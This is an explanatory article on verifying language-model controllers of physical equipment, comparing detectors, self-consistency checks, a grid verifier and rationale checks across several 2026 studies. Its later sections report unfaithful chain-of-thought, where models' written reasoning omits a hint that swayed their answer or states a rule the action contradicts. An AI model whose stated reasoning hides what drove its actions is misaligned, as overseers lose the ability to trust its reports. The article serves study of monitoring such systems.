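### A forecast in place of a simulator

*Neuro-Agentic Control*, the study in which a language model sometimes proposed filling a tank that it was supposed to drain, uses a forecast instead of a physical simulation. TimesFM, a Google model trained on a large collection of time series, predicts the water level for the next 24 time steps from the last 720. If the predicted peak exceeds 1,000 mm, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite proposes three ways to drain the tank, each with a rate μ in millimetres per step and a duration δ in steps. The software then adds the effect of each drain to the forecast ŷ:

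ŷ′(t) = ŷ(t) + μ · min(t + 1, δ).

Suppose the forecast for t = 9 is 1,050 mm. A rate of −20 for five steps lowers it by 100 mm to 950 mm. A rate of +20 raises it to 1,150 mm, so the software rejects that proposal. The software selects whichever of the three proposals has the lowest predicted peak, or none if doing nothing gives a lower peak.

In 15 trials, the researchers added sudden spikes, slow drifts or noise to the tank level in recorded data from a water-treatment test plant. They report that the system prevented five breaches, or 33.3% of all trials. In seven of the trials, however, the forecast never reached 1,000 mm, so there was no breach to prevent. The system prevented five of the eight predicted breaches, or 62.5%.

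The choice of denominator also changes the comparison with two older types of neural network, an LSTM and a TCN, which the researchers used in place of TimesFM. The LSTM prevented four breaches, which is 26.7% of the trials but all of the breaches it predicted. The TCN prevented two of the six it predicted. Neither way of counting gives a fair ranking, because each version was scored on its own forecast. A breach counted as prevented if the forecast stayed below 1,000 mm after the software subtracted the drained water. No water was actually drained, and the straight-line formula used for the subtraction ignores effects such as changes in inflow.

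The study doesn't give a detection rate for hallucinations either. The software selected one of three proposals in each of eight trials, so it would have rejected 16 of the 24 even if all had been sound. The published account doesn't report how many of the 16 were hallucinations and how many were merely weaker than the selected drain. Catching the wrong signs didn't require a forecast, because the software already had a rule that the rate must be negative. With the forecast, one control cycle took 1.5 to 2.5 seconds.

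### Asking the model several times

Self-consistency is agreement among several answers to the same prompt. Suppose the model controlling the enclosure returns h = 0.8 at 26.0 °C, and four more requests return 0, 0, 0.1 and 0. The median of the five answers is 0, so the first answer's residual, its difference from the median, is 0.8. The software can calculate this by subtraction because the commands are numbers, and it doesn't need a formula for the enclosure.

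*Geometry Guided Self-Consistency for Physical AI* (2026) describes a similar comparison for robots. Software samples several short sequences of robot movements and measures the distances between them. The smaller the distance, the more similarly two sequences would move the robot. The software uses these distances to select a sequence, not to detect errors.

Checking whether answers agree misses any mistake the model makes every time. If a confusing prompt leads it to swap the inside and outside temperatures in all five answers, the answers agree and the check passes them.

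Even a check that detects wrong answers may not improve the results. Sethi (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Correction*, tested a small model on arithmetic problems and on household tasks in a text simulation. One check reworded the prompt three times and counted how many of the new answers matched the original. Its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, was 0.990, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Yet every task had the same outcome as it would have had with a single answer, and the check used 4.32 times as many requests. The check replaced suspicious answers with new ones from the same model, so even perfect detection wouldn't help if the replacements were also wrong. A controller with a conventional fallback has an advantage because its replacement doesn't come from the model.

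### A planner that abstains

Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model*, compare predicted outcomes instead of the actions themselves. Their planner responds to cyberattacks on computer networks. At each stage, a language model proposes N actions and predicts for each the time T that recovery will still take afterwards. If T̄ is the average prediction, the consistency of the set is

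λ = exp(−(β/N) Σ (Tᵢ − T̄)²).

The sum is zero when all predictions are equal, which gives λ = 1. As the predictions differ more, λ falls toward 0, and β sets how quickly. If λ is at or below a threshold, the planner abstains, gets feedback from a digital twin or an expert on its preferred action, and asks the model for new proposals. Otherwise it takes the action with the shortest predicted time.

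In one of the researchers' examples, the predictions are 10, 12 and 11, and β is 0.9. The squared differences from the mean add up to 2, so λ = exp(−0.9 × 2/3) = 0.55. The researchers present this as a case in which the predictions are similar, but the threshold in their experiments was 0.9, so the planner would have abstained. Even predictions of 10, 10 and 11 give 0.82, so if the model predicts whole numbers, all three have to be identical to reach the threshold.

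The function can also accept contradictory commands. If the model proposes full heat, the fan alone and no action for the enclosure, and predicts seven more minutes for each, λ is 1 and the planner picks one of the three at random. Conversely, three accurate predictions for actions of different quality give a low consistency. The result also depends on the units. Predictions of 7, 7 and 8 minutes give 0.82, while the same times in seconds give almost zero.

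To set the threshold, Hammar and colleagues collected 100 sets of proposals for which the planner's choice was a hallucination. For a permitted rate of 5%, the threshold in their theorem is the 96th lowest consistency among these sets, since 101 × 0.95 rounds up to 96. At most four of the 100 then lie above the threshold, and a new hallucination of the same kind goes undetected with a probability of at most 5%. This guarantee requires a collection of known hallucinations and does not limit false alarms. Conformal p-values do limit false alarms, using clean examples.

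On data from 25 recorded incidents, the probability of a hallucination was 0.02 with abstention and 0.06 without it. The planner requested feedback an average of 2.24 times, and an average of 1.13 of those requests were unnecessary. These results concern network security, and Hammar and colleagues count any action that fails to shorten the expected recovery as a hallucination. By that definition, leaving the enclosure's fan off to protect the plant from a draught would also count as a hallucination.

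### The power-feeder experiment

Bahi and Masrur compared rules, anomaly detectors, simulation and repeated answers on the same errors. The errors were in messages from the forecaster, the voltage estimator and the language-model dispatcher on their simulated 97-bus feeder.

A good model may make too few errors for this kind of comparison. Sethi had this problem in a second experiment with a larger model. The model got only four answers wrong in one set of problems, and the statistical test needed at least six changed outcomes, so even a perfect check could not have produced a significant result.

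Bahi and Masrur therefore planted errors. On the 52 test days, each step with no error under way had a 10% chance of starting one. The test software chose one of the three programs, one of the eight error types and a severity, then altered that program's messages for one to four steps. The next program received the altered messages, so one planted error could cause others further down the chain. A reference controller ran the simulated grid throughout, so the experiment measured detection separately from the damage that an error would have caused.

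A message counted as wrong if a planted error, or a later error it caused, exceeded the tolerance. By this rule, 3.7% of the scored messages were wrong. A message altered by less than the tolerance counted as sound. The researchers set aside messages whose only errors were the programs' own and examined them separately.

The verifier, GridAnchor, first calculates the differences between the claims, the measurements and a simplified model of the grid. For example, it compares the estimated voltages with readings from 16 meters and with the voltages that the forecast implies, and it compares the power measured at the substation with the forecast total. A small transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, then combines these differences into a score for each claim. Training it on planted errors from other days took less than ten minutes on two ordinary processor cores.

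The other detectors included:

- **Rules:** plausible ranges, seasonal upper limits for wind and solar output, and limits on sudden changes.
- **A bad-data test:** the statistical method that grid operators use to find faulty meters, applied here to the programs' claims.
- **An isolation forest and an autoencoder:** both fitted to clean messages and measurements.
- **Self-consistency:** a comparison with five separately trained forecasters, five estimators and five sampled answers from the dispatcher.
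- **A digital twin:** a power-flow simulation that takes the forecast and the dispatcher's action as inputs.

The researchers tuned every detector on separate days, with at most ten configurations each, and used the same conformal calibration for all of them.

### How to read the scores

The main measure is the area under the precision-recall curve, or AUPRC. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong messages that the detector flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging a message raises recall but usually adds false alarms, which lowers precision. The curve shows precision at every level of recall, and the area under it summarises the detector's performance across all thresholds in one number.

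Suppose a detector ranks ten messages by suspicion, and the two wrong ones are in first and third place. Flagging only the first message gives a precision of 1 and finds half of the errors. Finding both errors requires flagging the first three messages, which lowers precision to 2/3. A common way to calculate the area under the precision-recall curve is to average the precision at each wrong message, which gives (1 + 2/3)/2 = 0.83. A random ranking scores about as high as the share of wrong messages, which is 0.037 in the test data.

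AUPRC is stricter than AUROC when errors are rare. The bad-data test had a high AUROC of 0.924 but an AUPRC of only 0.576. With 26 correct messages for every wrong one, even a small share of badly ranked correct messages produces many false alarms.

| Detector | AUPRC, all messages | AUPRC, dispatcher only | Errors caught at 1% false alarms | Time per step (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital twin | 0.458 | 0.662 | 56.1% | 1.1 |
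| Isolation forest | 0.547 | 0.436 | 49.4% | 33.5 |
| Bad-data test | 0.576 | 0.605 | 57.6% | 1.5 |
| Rules | 0.742 | 0.739 | 71.7% | 0.9 |
| Autoencoder, tolerance-aware | 0.811 | 0.753 | 81.3% | 1.7 |
| Self-consistency | 0.830 | 0.689 | 67.8% | 99.7 |
| Autoencoder | 0.837 | 0.672 | 77.4% | 1.7 |
| GridAnchor | 0.846 | 0.905 | 81.4% | 4.0 |
| Self-consistency, tolerance-aware | 0.874 | 0.705 | 86.2% | 84.9 |

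GridAnchor leads the plain autoencoder by 0.009 overall, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference (−0.014 to 0.032) includes zero, so the test days don't show which is better. Tolerance-aware self-consistency's lead over GridAnchor is also within the margin of error.

GridAnchor is well ahead in the dispatcher column, which matters most for LLM controllers. The autoencoder and the self-consistency check have no physical model of what an action does. Resampling the dispatcher also doesn't help if the error came from the forecaster, because every sample starts from the same wrong forecast.

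Hand-written rules scored higher on the dispatcher than both ordinary anomaly detectors, the autoencoder and the isolation forest, and they were the fastest method tested. Their lead over the autoencoder is uncertain because their score varied widely between the three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.097. The isolation forest did worst. Neither anomaly detector received the physical residuals as features, so the experiment doesn't show how well a simple detector would do with them.

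The digital twin scored low overall because it takes the forecast as given and so can't find errors in it. Its AUPRC for the forecaster was 0.051. It also needed far less computing time than the twin in *OperAItor*, since a single power-flow calculation for this feeder takes about a millisecond. The speed of a simulation depends on the equipment and on how far ahead it has to predict.

### How much the tolerance matters

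The tolerance-aware variants count only the part of a deviation that exceeds a chosen multiple of the tolerance. Bahi and Masrur added them because GridAnchor's training labels already reflected the tolerances, which gave it an advantage over detectors that had no tolerance information.

The false alarms show how large this advantage was. Messages that the test software had altered by less than the tolerance made up only 7.6% of the sound messages. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, however, they accounted for all the false alarms of the plain self-consistency check, 95% of the autoencoder's and 48% of GridAnchor's. The self-consistency check had correctly detected a change in these messages, but the change was too small to count. With the tolerances, its AUPRC rose from 0.830 to 0.874. The autoencoder's AUPRC rose on the dispatcher but fell overall.

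For an engineer, this means that the tolerance has to be part of the detector as well as of the definition.

### Error types, unseen errors and a second feeder

The overall scores don't show the large differences between error types. Bahi and Masrur also scored each type separately, against messages from steps with no planted error. GridAnchor scored below the best of the other detectors on every type. Its AUPRC was 0.224 for stale values, 0.438 for slow drift and 0.577 for unfaithful rationales, while self-consistency stayed above 0.931 on all types.

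That result overstates how well self-consistency works. The test software altered a message after the program had produced it, so the alteration was immediately apparent when the message was compared with the other forecasters and fresh samples, which didn't contain it. If the model itself makes the mistake, new answers may repeat it.

GridAnchor's overall score is higher than you would expect from its separate scores because those scores leave out messages altered by less than the tolerance. GridAnchor distinguishes these messages from real errors better than the plain self-consistency check does.

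GridAnchor was tested on unfamiliar errors by leaving one error type out of training at a time. For six of the eight types, its AUPRC on the missing type changed by less than 0.05. Its AUPRC on unfaithful rationales stayed at 0.56, presumably because the residual between the stated and calculated results reveals the contradiction even when the network has not seen an example.

Stale values and drift were the exceptions. Without training examples, the score fell from 0.174 to 0.043 for stale values and from 0.902 to 0.237 for drift. Their residuals are about as large as ordinary errors, so the network has to learn how they develop over time. The drift score of 0.902 came from a single training run, and other random starting values gave scores as low as 0.116.

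The researchers then applied the trained verifier to a second simulated feeder with 122 buses. They recalculated the normal spread of the residuals and recalibrated the thresholds but did not retrain the verifier. Its AUPRC was 0.719, compared with 0.788 for a version trained on the new feeder. An autoencoder fitted to clean data from that feeder reached 0.740, and self-consistency reached 0.783. An engineer with a clean log from new equipment may therefore do as well with a simple detector fitted to that log as with a more elaborate one trained on other equipment.

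### Errors that nobody planted

The programs also made errors of their own, though the dispatcher made few. Over 52 days, it sent a hallucinated message in 19 of 4,992 steps (0.38%). In 18 of these, it stated a total curtailment that did not follow from its action. The other was an unsafe action. A correct forecast would have prevented about 37% of the 19 errors, so the dispatcher itself caused only about 12.

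GridAnchor flagged all 18 false statements and the unsafe action, with the test for each claim set to a 5% false-alarm rate. This is the best available evidence that a consistency check can catch a language model's own contradictions, but 18 cases are few. A detector that missed 15% of such errors would still catch all 18 about one time in 20. These errors were also the easiest kind for this method to catch, because it can compare the stated total directly with a sum.

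Wrong load forecasts were far more common and much harder to detect. They occurred in 17.3% of the forecaster's messages, and GridAnchor flagged only 26.9% of the wrong values. An error in the forecast for one bus barely shows in the measurements from the same step, so the residuals stay small. Self-consistency had an AUPRC of 0.986 on planted forecast errors, but here it found only 19.4% of the wrong values, because forecasters trained on the same data tend to make the same errors.

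When Bahi and Masrur counted natural errors as well as planted ones, 9.1% of the messages were wrong and every detector's AUPRC fell, with GridAnchor dropping to 0.457 and the autoencoder to 0.489. A larger share of wrong messages normally raises AUPRC, so the drop shows that the natural errors were harder to find than the planted ones.

### How many alarms are right

The share of flags that are right depends on how common errors are, as well as on the detector. Let π be the share of wrong messages, d the share of them that the detector catches, and a the false-alarm rate. The share of flags that are right is then

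πd / (πd + (1 − π)a).

GridAnchor caught 81.4% of the planted errors at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The table shows what these rates would mean for 10,000 messages, first with the experiment's share of errors and then with the dispatcher's natural error rate.

| | 3.7% wrong | 0.38% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong messages | 370 | 38 |
| Wrong messages flagged | 301 | 31 |
| Sound messages | 9,630 | 9,962 |
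| Sound messages flagged | 96 | 100 |
| Share of flags that are right | 76% | 24% |

The share of correct flags from the same detector falls from three in four to one in four only because errors are rarer. The second column is an illustration, since the 81.4% comes from errors planted in the messages of all three programs, but the arithmetic applies to any controller that rarely makes mistakes. At one command a minute, the detector would raise about 19 flags a day for the enclosure, four or five of them correct.

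If the detector caught all 38 errors, the share of correct flags would rise only from 24% to 28%. Reducing false alarms would help much more. At the original detection rate, half of the flags would be correct if the false-alarm rate fell to 0.31%. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the usual setting in the feeder experiment, at most 7% would be correct.

### From a tiny language model to a large one

Bahi and Masrur trained their 0.83-million-parameter dispatcher from scratch to imitate a reference controller on 36,000 examples. It handles only numbers in a fixed format, so unlike a large general-purpose model, it can't misread an instruction in English, give a false explanation for a correct command or refer to historical data that nobody retrieved. The 0.38% error rate therefore can't be used to estimate how often GPT-4o or a newer model would contradict its readings, and the detection rates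 may not hold for the errors such a model makes.

Self-consistency scores are especially hard to transfer to larger models. Sethi cites an audit by Ding (2026), which found that agreement among answers is least reliable as a sign of correctness in over-confident frontier models. Sampling would also take longer. The tiny dispatcher produced five sampled answers, together with the extra forecasts and estimates, in about a tenth of a second, far less time than a single request to a large model takes.

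The physical residuals depend less on the model, because the gap between a stated curtailment and the calculated one is the same whichever program produced the two numbers. But this comparison also needs an accurate formula, and the experiment favoured the residuals here because the same simulation supplied both the measurements and the labels. Bahi and Masrur list this as a limitation, along with the lack of field data.

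An engineer who wants rates for a particular model has to collect that model's errors on the equipment it controls. If the model erred as rarely as the dispatcher, collecting 100 natural errors would take about nine months at one step every 15 minutes, or 18 days at one step a minute.

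## When the stated reasoning and the action diverge

On Bahi and Masrur's simulated feeder, most of the hallucinated actions that the dispatcher produced on its own were safe commands with a false statement of the total curtailment. An engineer has to decide whether a false explanation is reason enough to stop a safe command.

### The argument for checking the rationale

A check on the rationale relies on a short argument:

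1. The rationale describes the state of the equipment correctly.
2. The action follows from the rationale.
3. Therefore, the action suits the state.

Software can test the first step by comparing the quoted readings with the sensor log, but a true description can still leave out something important. Suppose the enclosure is at 26.0 °C, and the model writes, "The enclosure is too warm, so the fan runs." The first half is true, and the command matches it. But if the outside air is at 30.0 °C, which the model left out of its rationale, the fan warms the enclosure.

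The second step depends on what "follows" means. "The enclosure is too warm, so it must cool" is consistent with any command that lowers the temperature. With 18.0 °C outside and the fan running, that includes full heat, because the heater adds 0.5 while the enclosure loses 0.8, a net change of −0.3. An action can also follow from a false belief. A model that mistakes the heater for a cooling device will conclude from a correct reading of 26.0 °C that the heater should run at full power.

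The conclusion therefore needs the stronger condition that every action the rationale allows suits every state in which the rationale is true. "Too warm, so it must cool" fails this test because it is true at both 22.3 °C and 30.0 °C, and it allows full heat with the fan on. A rationale that gives both temperatures, the setpoint and the exact command passes if the command is right. But software that can check whether the command is right could have judged the action without the rationale.

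A stated rationale that is false or contradicts the action doesn't prove that the action is wrong.

### The possible combinations

Each of the three comparisons can end in agreement or disagreement, which gives eight combinations. The table shows them for the enclosure at 26.0 °C, with 18.0 °C outside, a setpoint of 22.0 °C and a previous heater level of 0.5. The last column shows the result of applying the hand-written rules. One combination appears twice because an action can be in the wrong direction, or in the right direction but the wrong size.

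| Rationale true? | Action follows? | Action suits the state? | Example | Rules that fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | "Too warm, and cooler outside, so the fan runs"; h = 0, f = 1 | None |
| Yes | Yes | No, wrong direction | "4.0 °C too warm, so full heat"; h = 1, f = 0 | Setpoint |
| Yes | Yes | No, wrong size | "4.0 °C too warm, so it must cool, by 0.3 °C"; h = 1, f = 1 | None |
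| Yes | No | Yes | "Too warm, but both devices stay off to protect the plant"; h = 0, f = 1 | Direction, effect |
| Yes | No | No | "Too warm, so the heater goes off and the fan runs"; h = 0.8, f = 0 | Direction, setpoint, effect |
| No | Yes | Yes | "It is 12.0 °C outside, so the fan runs"; h = 0, f = 1 | Reading, effect |
| No | Yes | No | "The enclosure is at 20.0 °C, so the heater runs"; h = 1, f = 0 | Reading, setpoint |
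| No | No | Yes | "The enclosure is at 20.0 °C, so it must warm up"; h = 0, f = 1 | Reading, direction, effect |
| No | No | No | "The enclosure is at 22.0 °C, so hold"; h = 1, f = 0 | Reading, direction, setpoint, effect |

The answer that combines full heat with the fan gives reasoning that is true but doesn't sufficiently support the action, and it includes a wrong number. It still passes every rule because the enclosure does cool, and by the amount the model predicted. An anomaly detector could still flag the answer if the log contains no instances of full heat at 26.0 °C.

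Three of the flagged answers contain the right command. In one of them, the model misreads the temperature as 20.0 °C and concludes that the enclosure must warm up, but then returns the command for cooling, so the two errors cancel. Correcting only the second error would make the result worse, because the model would then switch on the heater.

The setpoint rule, which ignores the rationale, flags all four commands that heat the enclosure and none of the correct ones. The rules that use the rationale flag all three correct commands that have faulty explanations. Such cases also occur outside invented examples. According to *FACT-E* (2026), which evaluates the reasoning of language models in general, models often reach correct answers through flawed or hallucinated steps.

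### Five models heating a box

Østensen, Mino Calero and colleagues (2026), at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, compared five models on a box with the same dimensions as the greenhouse of Rasheed and colleagues. The models were Gemma-3 (1 billion parameters), Phi-4 Mini (3.8 billion), Mistral (7 billion), Qwen-3 (14 billion) and GPT-4o (size not public). Every minute for about six hours, each model received the inside temperature, the outside temperature and a changing setpoint. It returned an explanation, a heater level from 0 to 1 and an on/off command for the fan. The prompt stated that the heater raises the temperature and the fan lowers it.

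The runs apparently used a simulation that the researchers had fitted to measurements from the real box. Like the enclosure's formula, the simulation's formula has one term for the heater and one for the fan, and it ignores heat loss through the walls.

Qwen-3 followed the setpoint best, with an average error of 0.086 °C. GPT-4o and Mistral had errors below 1 °C, although Mistral lagged behind the setpoint by 15 to 20 minutes. Gemma-3 and Phi-4 Mini kept the box several degrees too cold for most of the run.

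In two further runs, the prompt asked for minimal use of either the heater or the fan. Qwen-3's error rose only to 0.098 and 0.104 °C, while Mistral's reached 6.536 °C in the run that discouraged heating. The researchers conclude that Mistral understood the penalty but couldn't balance it against the setpoint. But their prompt ranked minimal heater use above accuracy, so Mistral was following the instruction literally when it almost never heated. Mistral also clearly erred when it ran the fan "to reduce the temperature" while the box was three degrees too cold.

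When Qwen-3 and GPT-4o could test plans on a simulator ten minutes ahead, they controlled the temperature more smoothly and overshot less.

Østensen and colleagues rated the explanations on five points:

- robustness to misinterpretation, or whether the model knows what the heater and the fan do
- coherence, or whether the explanation matches the command
- depth, or whether it goes beyond the direction of the correction
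- cohesiveness, or whether it connects the devices' effects, the temperature error and the goal
- temporal reasoning, or whether it considers past settings and how the temperature will develop

Only the first two concern contradictions that software could test for. The other three describe the quality of the explanation, which can be shallow even when the command is correct. The researchers assigned the ratings by their own judgement and left numerical measures of explanation quality to future work.

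Gemma-3 regularly confused the effects of the heater and the fan, and Phi-4 Mini did so occasionally. These two models' actions also contradicted their explanations most often. The researchers found the two largest models always coherent, but their published examples include exceptions. In one, GPT-4o gave the previous heater level as 0.40 and wrote that it would "slightly reduce" it, but returned 0.50. In another, it wrote that it would reduce the heater to zero, but its plan began with 0.50.

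The examples also include natural cases of several combinations in the table. With the box 1.6 degrees too cold, Phi-4 Mini correctly wrote that the heater should increase, then set it to 0.05. At the heating rate in the study's simulations, the box would take about two hours to warm by 1.6 degrees at that setting, compared with about six minutes at full power. In another test, the box was five degrees too warm, and Phi-4 Mini returned full heat "to reduce temperature". The stated reasoning matched the action, but both were wrong and contradicted the prompt's description of the heater.

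Gemma-3 made two errors that cancelled out. When the box was exactly at its setpoint of 25 °C, Gemma-3 wrote that it was too warm and needed cooling, but left both devices off, which was correct. When the researchers lowered the setpoint to 20 °C, Gemma-3 gave the same explanation and the same command. The explanation was now true, but the command was wrong because the box did need cooling.

The researchers conclude that explanation quality correlated strongly with control performance. This is true of the broad difference between the smallest and largest models, but the study compared only five models, and the one with the best explanations did not have the best control. GPT-4o gave the most forward-looking explanations, but Qwen-3 was more accurate in all three runs. Phi-4 Mini became more accurate when the prompt discouraged using the fan, which the researchers attribute to a simpler strategy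 rather than better understanding.

The models date from 2023 to 2025, and several are very small by current standards, so their confusion about what a heater does is poor evidence about models released in 2026. GPT-4o's two mistakes are more relevant because it otherwise controlled the system competently, but two selected examples can't establish how often such mistakes occur.

### Poker as a source of rates

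Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, measured how often models contradict their own reasoning in a Texas Hold'em poker simulator. Poker doesn't involve physical control, but each decision has a few permitted actions and a reference answer that software can calculate.

The reference rule compares two numbers. Equity is the chance of winning the hand, which the software estimated from 500 simulations. Pot odds are the cost of staying in divided by the pot including that payment, so paying 10 chips to compete for a pot of 50 gives 10/60 = 0.167. The rule is to fold if equity is below the pot odds, raise if equity is more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call (pay to stay in without raising).

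The first test compared the decision in the model's text with the action it took. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-Reasoner played 200 hands each. One program searched the prose for phrases such as "should raise" and took the last match as the decision. Another read the decision from a labelled line that the prompt had told the model to include.

| Model | Mismatch, free text | Answers parsed | Mismatch, decision tag | Answers parsed |
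|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.4% | 51% | 0.7% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22.0% | 76% | 1.8% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | not meaningful | 0.7% | 1.4% | 62% |

Most of the free-text mismatches were caused by the program's search for phrases. Players discuss several options before choosing one, so the search can easily pick the wrong option from a sentence like "I could call here, but raising is stronger." At one command a minute, a mismatch rate of 22 to 26% would stop about 320 to 380 of the enclosure's commands a day. With the tag, that would fall to between 10 and 26 a day.

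The low mismatch rates mostly show that models can copy a word, because the model writes its decision and then repeats it in the command. For DeepSeek-Reasoner, missing tags are a bigger practical problem than mismatches. It often ended its turn before writing the tag, and a controller would have to treat each of these answers as a format error.

Wang's second test examined the step from the reasoning to the decision. The model had to write its equity estimate, the pot odds, the rule and its decision on separate lines. Claude Haiku 4.5 made 2,032 decisions in this format, of which 1,928 were complete enough to analyse. It chose the reference action in 62.1% of these and a different one in 731 cases. For 653 of the errors, all four lines were readable:

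- In 37.8%, the equity estimate was off by more than 0.15.
- In 33.4%, or 218 cases, the inputs were plausible and the rule was correct, but the decision didn't follow from them.
- The remaining 28.8% were close to a threshold.

In one of the 218 cases, Haiku estimated its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167. Under the rule it had just written, it should have raised, because its equity was well above the raising threshold of 0.217. It called instead, citing the hand's "marginal strength". Of the 218 decisions, 99.5% were more cautious than the rule required. This asymmetry may come partly from the game, since raising is the boldest option and any departure from it is cautious. But equity averaged 0.19 above the threshold for raising, so these were not borderline cases.

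Wang then told the model to apply the rule mechanically, without adding qualitative reservations. In a direct comparison, this reduced misapplied rules from 13.9% to 6.8% of all decisions and raised agreement with the reference from 60.6% to 68.8%. Nearly all the remaining misapplications still erred toward caution. Since an instruction halved the rate, the misapplications came at least partly from hedging rather than an inability to compare two numbers.

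DeepSeek-Reasoner had a different mix of errors. Misapplied rules made up only 8.4% of its interpretable errors, and wrong equity estimates made up about half. A check tuned to one model's errors may therefore not suit another model.

Wang argues that these results do not depend on the reference rule, because they compare the model's decision with its own stated rule. That is true of each contradiction, but the count does depend on the reference rule, because Wang looked for misapplied rules only among decisions that differed from the reference. If a wrong equity estimate and a misapplied rule together produced the reference action, Wang did not count the case, so contradictions may occur in more than 11.3% of decisions.

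### Let the model state its inputs and let code draw the conclusion

One lesson for LLM controllers is to request the decision in a labelled field, as the hand-written rules already do. Another is to check how the model reached that decision. If the model gives its readings and its rule, software can apply the rule to the readings and compare the result with the command. Comparing only the stated decision with the command would have accepted Haiku's call with an equity of 0.42.

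Averaging the signed differences between a model's commands and its stated rule can reveal a bias that a tolerance on each step misses. Suppose a model sets the heater 0.05 lower on average than its rule requires, and the commands scatter around that average with a standard deviation of 0.05. No single command looks unusual, but the average over 100 independent steps has a standard error of 0.05/√100 = 0.005, so the bias is ten standard errors from zero. Neighbouring minutes are not independent, so a real log would need more steps.

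If a rule is clear enough to apply mechanically, code can apply it without mistakes, and the model is useful only for inputs that need judgement. *Separating Diagnosis from Control* (Zhong, Su and Witbrock, 2026) tested this division in a simulated care home with 30 residents. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model assessed which residents were at risk from loneliness. In one version, fixed formulas turned its assessments into small changes to social events and home visits. In another, the model chose the settings itself. After 200 days, average loneliness was 0.607 with the formulas, 0.687 with the model's own settings and 0.717 with no intervention.

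The difference was consistent over four test runs, but it doesn't show the model's diagnosis was useful. In every run, the formulas raised home visits to the highest level allowed. A fixed policy at that level might have done as well, but the one Zhong and colleagues tested offered fewer visits. The formulas also limited each change to 0.05, while the model could choose any permitted value. An engineer could impose the same limit on a model's commands.

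### Why the rationale may not explain the number

A language model calculates each new token from all the text before it. When it writes the heater level, it can use the original readings in the prompt as well as the rationale, so the rationale may have little or no influence on the level.

Researchers study this problem mostly with chain-of-thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. They call the reasoning faithful if it reflects how the model reached the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes the faithful case as a path from the prompt through the reasoning to the answer. The reasoning must contain all the relevant information from the prompt, and changing the reasoning must change the answer. Otherwise, the reasoning can look sufficient and agree with the answer even though the model answered directly from the prompt.

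The cancelling errors in the enclosure case suggest such a shortcut. A model that wrote "20.0 °C, so it must warm up" and then ran the fan evidently didn't base the command on that sentence. It may have used the 26.0 °C in the prompt. When the rationale and the command agree, the answer alone doesn't show whether the model took a shortcut.

Hiding the prompt while the model writes the command would not be a simple remedy. *CASE* (2026) explains that the model also uses internal states it formed while reading the prompt, and these can carry information that its written reasoning doesn't show. Training a model to answer only from its written reasoning is possible in principle, but it can produce poor reasoning that just states the answer. For the enclosure, the model might write "The heater should be at 0", which matches h = 0 but gives no reason for that setting.

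Experiments with hints show that a model's stated reasoning often omits something that influenced its answer. Researchers add a hint to the prompt, see whether the answer changes to match it, and check whether the reasoning mentions it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites results by Chen and colleagues (2025) in which models trained to reason by reinforcement learning acknowledged the hint less than 20% of the time. In the enclosure, the hint could be an operator's note, "It feels cold in there." The model might turn up the heater because of the note but write a rationale that cites only the thermometer.

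That figure doesn't carry over directly to heater control. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* argues that a task's difficulty affects how much the written reasoning matters. Comparing a temperature with a setpoint is easy, so a model can probably do it without writing out its reasoning, but a plan for several devices may depend on the written steps. Measured rates also vary with the method. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison in which three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave faithfulness rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, and Wang's two parsers differed even more.

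In the labelled format for the hand-written rules, the prose rationale comes after the commands, so it can't have influenced them. Østensen and colleagues put the explanation first, so it could have influenced the commands but didn't necessarily do so.

An engineer can test whether a model acted for its stated reason by changing the factor given as decisive and checking whether the behaviour changes as the reasoning implies. *Position* (2026), a paper on training models to be self-consistent, describes this test. For example, if the stated reason for running a fan is that the outside air is cooler, the engineer changes the outside temperature in the prompt from 18.0 to 30.0 °C and submits it again. If the model still runs the fan, the outside temperature was not the real reason. The test needs at least one more request for each factor, so it is better suited to logged prompts than to live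 control.

The published answers from the Norwegian box include an accidental version of this test. In all three runs, Gemma-3's stated reason for its command was that the box was above the setpoint. Neither the wording nor the command changed in any run when the setpoint changed from 25 to 20 °C, so the setpoint evidently did not determine the command.

Checking a single step doesn't require a faithful rationale. If the readings are right and the command has the stated effect, the command is sound whatever produced it. Faithfulness matters when someone uses the rationale to predict what the model will do next. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) argues that reasoning which only appears faithful leads people to trust a model without good grounds. An operator who has read a hundred sensible rationales may expect sensible behaviour at a temperature the model has never encountered,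 but the rationales alone don't support that expectation.

### Should a mismatch stop the command?

One view is that software should block any action that contradicts the model's stated reasoning, because the contradiction shows that something went wrong. Another is that only the command's predicted effect should count, because the equipment responds only to the command. Some safety filters take the second approach, changing an action only as much as needed to keep the equipment within its limits, without using the model's explanation.

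Chang and Geng (2026), in *RAudit*, provide evidence for blocking. They gave models 500 maths problems with a confident but wrong hint, and some models derived the correct answer and then replaced it with the one in the hint. A second model, which did not know the correct answer, judged only whether the steps supported the conclusion, and the first model then revised its work. Llama 3.3 70B solved 96.2% of the problems without hints, 90.2% with them and 96.6% after this audit. The models were mostly older ones, but the result shows that a mismatch between reasoning and answer can expose a wrong answer even when the correct one is unknown.

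*Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result with a simulated robot arm. The model writes a short plan, such as picking up a can of soup, and then generates movements. Before the arm moves, the software samples ten possible sequences and simulates them. GPT-4o compares each predicted final image with the plan, and the arm carries out the first sequence that matches. On familiar tasks, this improved success by 8%, to between 94 and 97%. On new combinations of familiar tasks, it did up to 15% better than earlier methods. When the models had larger training sets, a method that scored movements without comparing them with a written plan succeeded in only about 15% of the new combinations.

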